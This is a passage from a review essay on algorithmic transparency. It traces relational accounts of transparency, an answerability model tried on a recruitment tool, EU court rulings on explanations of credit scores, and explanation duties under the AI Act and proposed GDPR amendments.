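| | 9. Reporting | Publish regular figures on use, accuracy and outcomes |

Under the principle of responsiveness, a company should give the phone number or email address of a qualified person instead of offering only a chatbot. Under the principle of reporting, the developer of a tool that predicts reoffending should publish where courts use it, how many decisions it has made and what the outcomes were.

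Felzmann and colleagues admit that the framework is "not a methodology in the narrow sense". It contains no technical tools and is meant for reflection, to help connect general ethical principles to the engineering of a particular system. They say the principles still need testing with developers, businesses and users. They also acknowledge that organisations may have no incentive to adopt them, and suggest that legislation might eventually provide one, as it did for privacy.

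The framework is intended mainly for engineers, who do not usually decide whether a company answers journalists or admits auditors. It also does not rank its principles, although Felzmann and colleagues point out that publishing more about a system can expose personal data or help people game it.

The sequel offers a standard of success, which the first article lacked. Under this standard, the best level of transparency is the one at which "desired and achieved transparency match" for the person or group concerned. The standard is unreliable by itself, because people who do not know that an algorithm is selecting their news will not ask for an explanation.

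### Later versions of the relational idea

Murray-Rust and his co-authors quote the 2019 article's call to understand transparency relationally and apply it to public services, where software may decide on benefits or issue parking fines. Residents cannot switch to another council, so they are almost completely locked in. Murray-Rust and colleagues therefore require that transparency connect to some possible action, such as contesting a decision or discovering that one belongs to a group suffering discrimination. It must also relate to people's experience of the service and be technically feasible to produce. They prefer that people receive information at the time of the decision, because delay makes it harder to respond and lets the damage continue. This improves on the 2019 account, in which a provider could be truthful and well-meaning while users remained unable to change anything. But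 their account is also conceptual, and they do not test whether residents who receive such information get better results.

*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) also treats trust in AI as a moral relationship, drawing partly on Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy that understands people through their ties to others. It proposes that regulations require developers to work with the communities their systems affect. Users would then help shape the system as well as judge its provider.

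Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) give the most exact version of the relational view in *Transparency as Answerability*. They formally define a system as transparent to someone to the degree that its structure can be used to answer that person's legitimate questions. They seem to have reached the relational idea independently, since they do not cite Felzmann and colleagues, though both groups draw on Ananny and Crawford.

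They represent a decision process as a network in which information sits at "sites" and moves through "channels" that transform it. A role R, such as job candidate or recruiter, is a triple ⟨Q, S, V⟩. Q is the set of questions that someone in the role legitimately needs answered, given the role's rights and duties. S is what that person knows about how the process is built, and V is what that person can see of actual cases, for instance in logs. A question is settled when the accessible information fits exactly one of its possible answers. The process is transparent to R if S settles every question in Q about structure and V settles every question in Q about particular cases.

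Hidden steps count heavily against transparency under these rules. Suppose the loan applicant can see six factors that went into her score, but an undisclosed seventh might have overridden them. She is not justified in concluding that the six produced the refusal, however clearly the bank describes them.

Brännström and colleagues tried the method on a commercial recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. The researchers drew on company and municipal documents and more than ten hours of interviews, and then rated 24 questions from five roles as answerable, partly answerable or blocked. They did this for the existing process and for three ways of adding the tool:

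- the tool takes in applications and filters them on mandatory requirements, and people assess everyone who passes;
- the tool's scores replace the recruiter's and hiring manager's own first scores, but the two still meet to choose a shortlist;
- the tool's ranking also replaces the meeting, so no human assesses candidates below the cut-off.

The same software was more transparent under some options than others. In the existing process and under the first option, a recruiter could verify that candidates had been treated consistently. Under the second, the recruiter could verify this only partly, from the records of actual cases, and under the third, not at all for candidates below the cut-off. Scoring candidates with the tool also made it partly possible to reconstruct whether recruiters had followed the proper procedure. Nobody could do this from the existing records, because recruiters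 made decisions in meetings and kept only informal notes.

The assessment also found that outsourced human evaluators scored a minority of candidates, and that the results didn't show which ones. Afterwards the municipality began logging its informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates humans had scored. The nine principles would probably not have led to such specific improvements. However, the ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that was paid to do the assessment.

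The method provides the measure of success that Felzmann and colleagues lacked, because one can count how many of a role's questions a system can answer. To do this, it leaves out much of what concerned them. Brännström and colleagues deliberately set aside whether the recipient would understand the answer, and their formal definition does not mention trust. Someone must also decide which questions are legitimate, and the model's accuracy depends on the information behind it. In their example of a hidden path, a hiring manager secretly advances friends who have not passed the selection meeting. The model would wrongly show that these candidates had passed it.

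Truthfulness and outside pressure therefore still matter. The municipality had leverage because it commissioned its assessment before adopting the tool, when it could still decide against using it. A rejected candidate who wanted to know whether a human or a machine had scored her would not have had that leverage.

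## How courts and lawmakers have defined explanation rights, 2023 to 2026

People a company has turned down rarely have that kind of leverage, so they depend on the law. The 2019 article left open how detailed an explanation must be, and it was unclear who owed one when a lender relied on someone else's software. The Court of Justice dealt with both points in two credit-score cases, in 2023 and 2025. Lawmakers created another right to an explanation in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation of AI systems. They have since postponed part of the Act and are now negotiating changes to the GDPR.

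### Credit scores as automated decisions

Banks often buy credit scores from an agency instead of calculating their own. If a bank refused our loan applicant because of a bought score, she could be left with nobody to explain the refusal. The agency could say that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision, and the bank could say that it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

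The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about the applicant. When the applicant asked for details, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that otherwise the agency would not have to explain its logic, and the lender usually could not.

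This partly answers Edwards and Veale's objection that Article 22 does not cover software used only to advise a human. But an applicant seldom knows how heavily a loan officer relied on her score, and a bank that treats the score as one factor among several may still fall outside the rule.

### The refused phone contract

The second case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from having to tell her more than it already had.

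The agency gave CK only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had breached Article 15, and the decision became final. But when CK tried to have it enforced, the City of Vienna rejected her application, finding that the agency had done enough, although the agency had given her nothing new since the ruling.

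CK challenged this before Vienna's Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed four things as a minimum:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

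So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. It derived this mainly from the purpose of the right, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision or express their view, as Article 22(3) allows, unless they understand the reasons for it. The agency must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, so a general account of how credit scoring works would not be enough.

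The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must find a simple way to explain even a complex process. The Vienna court could, for example, decide that it is enough for the agency to tell CK how much different data would have changed her result. If her address had counted against her, the agency might tell her what her score would have been at another address.

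The judgment is less clear about how much CK must learn about how the agency used each item of her data. One paragraph requires only that she can understand which of her data the agency used. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but the addition is a fair summary, since an account of the principles actually applied would have to cover how the agency used the data.

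The Court held that if the "actual" profiling behind the score differed from what the agency had reported, the agency must explain the difference. CK could also use her right of access to obtain the credit profile the operator had relied on.

The agency also could not withhold the information just by claiming a trade secret. A company that makes such a claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret was incompatible with this requirement, because national law cannot decide in advance how those interests will be weighed.

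### How the ruling compares with the 2019 article

The judgment largely vindicates Selbst and Powles, including their view that information is meaningful if it helps people exercise their rights. Wachter and colleagues were correct that Recital 71 is not binding by itself, but the Court used it to interpret Article 15, which is binding. Their narrower reading of Article 15 no longer holds.

Felzmann and colleagues' practical advice to prefer main factors or counterfactuals to technical detail now looks good. One of their definitions of retrospective transparency is a "step by step" description, which the Court rejected as a way to explain a decision to the person it affects, though an auditor may still need it.

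A counterfactual explanation can be true and still leave out something important. A bank could tell an applicant that it would have approved a smaller loan without mentioning that it would also have approved the same loan in a richer postcode. The legal experts whom State and colleagues consulted similarly worried that such explanations would not help much in checking for discrimination. The Court said only that a national court could find this kind of explanation sufficiently transparent, so it remains possible to demand more.

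The applicant also has difficulty knowing whether an explanation is true. This was the Vienna court's main concern and the reason its expert wanted other scores for comparison. The Court of Justice did not give CK a general right to enough information to verify the explanation herself. Where a company claims secrecy, an authority or court can inspect information that she cannot, which is close to the outside accountability that Felzmann and colleagues demanded.

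CK's case also shows how weak outside accountability can be in practice, since few people would pursue a dispute over a 10-euro phone contract for as long as she did. More than five years after she won a final judgment, the courts were still working out what the agency had to tell her.

### Three kinds of transparency in the AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies only when a decision counts as automated. The AI Act instead sets duties according to risk. It classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except when the software is used to detect financial fraud. Three of the Act's articles concern transparency, each for a different audience.

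| Article | Who must inform whom | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider of a high-risk system informs its deployer | Instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations, known risks and human oversight |
| 50 | Providers and deployers of certain systems inform the people exposed to them | Notice that they are dealing with AI, and labels on some AI-generated content |
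| 86 | The deployer informs a person affected by a decision | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

In the loan example, Article 13 would help the bank understand software it has bought, but the applicant would never see the instructions. Article 50 would require the developer of the bank's chatbot to make sure customers know they are not talking to a human, unless this is obvious, but it would not help the applicant find out why the bank refused her.

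Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a loan applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the bank if it based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so Article 86 can cover cases in which a loan officer considers a score without drawing strongly on it. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so the GDPR would probably still govern a fully automated refusal.

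The two rights also differ in whom the applicant can ask for an explanation. After *SCHUFA*, she may be able to demand one from the agency that produced the score. Under Article 86, she asks the bank, which may know little about the software unless the provider has supplied the information that Article 13 requires.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 to systems listed in Annex III, such as those for credit scoring and recruitment, and from August 2027 to systems covered by product safety laws in Annex I. A package of amendments known as the AI omnibus moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, which attributes the delay to late standards, late guidance and late preparations by national authorities. Parliament approved the package in June 2026, according to the European Parliament's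 press release *AI Act* (2026), and the Council scheduled its approval for 29 June.

The delay applies to Article 13 because it is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk, and its general starting date was August 2026. But the Commission proposed extra time for generative systems already on the market to meet the Article 50 duty to mark their output in a form that machines can detect.

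Article 86's start date is less clear. The article is in the Act's chapter on monitoring and market surveillance, and the Commission's proposal postponed only rules in the chapter on high-risk systems. But the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that Article 86 covers nothing until they apply in December 2027. If the bank is wrong, it must already give applicants an explanation, even though its supplier does not yet have to provide the instructions that would help it do so.

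### The proposal to amend the GDPR

The Commission proposed a further package, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. It would amend the GDPR and laws on cookies, data sharing and the reporting of cyber incidents. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a first attempt failed. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), contains detailed changes to the articles on which explanation rights depend. The Council revised its text between June and October, so the draft is only a guide to the position it agreed.

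The change to Article 13 of the GDPR would matter little to the loan applicant. The June draft relaxes the duty to inform people when a controller handles little data, has a direct and limited relationship with them, as a craftsman does with clients, and can expect them to know who has their data and why. A controller that makes automated decisions under Article 22(1) would not qualify. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a compromise draft also excluded employment and dealings with public authorities.

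The June draft keeps the wording of Article 15, but its change to Article 12(5) would affect people who make requests under Article 15. Controllers may already refuse or charge for requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Commission wanted this to include access requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The June draft refers instead to an abusive intention that the controller can demonstrate, and gives the example of someone who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit.

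The Council's version is safer for people who want to act on an explanation. Under the Commission's proposal, a company could have told CK that she was interested in a phone contract and not in protecting her data, even though the Court regards contesting the decision as the main purpose of the right. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would let controllers refuse, delay or charge for requests on claims of abuse. Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study concluding that the proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

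The Commission proposed to replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when such decisions are allowed. EDRi called this a shift from a prohibition with exceptions to a "permission with conditions". By March 2026 a first Council compromise had dropped the change, and EDRi welcomed its removal in *The Digital Omnibus*. The June draft rewords the article again. Its recital describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but also permits a bank to rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the same decision.

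The second point matters more in practice than the choice between a prohibition and a permission. Under the present wording, an applicant can argue that an automated refusal was not "necessary" for a contract because an employee could have assessed her. Under the proposed wording, she could no longer make that argument. She would keep her rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, which the June draft repeats, and her right to an explanation under Article 15. These rights would matter more if banks automated more of their decisions.

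Public debate about the October text has focused on other matters. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. In *AI* (2026), noyb, the privacy group led by Max Schrems, attacks a new article on using personal data for AI. noyb claims that the article would make such processing automatically lawful, and Schrems calls it "digital expropriation". Rudl gives a milder account in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), in which companies would still need a legitimate interest under Article 6 and people could still object. noyb also counts Germany among the supporters, while Rudl reports that it voted against, together with Austria and Estonia. noyb's criticism does not address whether people can get an explanation of a decision.

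Parliament has not yet adopted a position, so it cannot begin negotiations with the Council. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. According to Rijo, noyb rated 248 of the amendments from the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, as weakening privacy. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that divisions within the same group led Parliament to pause its internal negotiations. Rudl expects a position in February 2027, which would miss the end-of-2026 date by which national leaders had asked for agreement on the package. Until Parliament and the Council agree, the current GDPR applies, as the Court has interpreted it.

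### Whether the article influenced the law

Scholars have cited the article 323 times, according to a Scopus figure on a University of Galway page, but no evidence links it to either ruling, the AI Act or the two omnibus packages.

The Court's approach to explanation in CK's case seems to have come from legal and regulatory sources rather than from Felzmann and colleagues' article. The Court relied on the wording and purpose of the GDPR, its own earlier rulings, its Advocate General's opinion, and guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. It cited no academic work. The guidelines already advised companies to find simple ways to explain the reasons for a decision and did not always expect them to disclose the full algorithm, so the Court could have reached the same result without the article.

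The AI Act's preamble refers to the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, on which Felzmann and colleagues also drew. Common sources therefore explain the similarities between the article and the Act better than the article's influence on the Act does.

The law has also adopted only part of the article's argument. Courts and legislators now tailor information to its audience, judge explanations by how useful they are to the recipient, and let outsiders inspect what companies keep secret. All of this is in the article, though much of it also appeared in earlier work. These rules don't include the article's more distinctive idea, that the value of an explanation depends on whether its provider deserves trust. For example, a bank with a long record of deceiving its customers owes the same explanation as an honest one.
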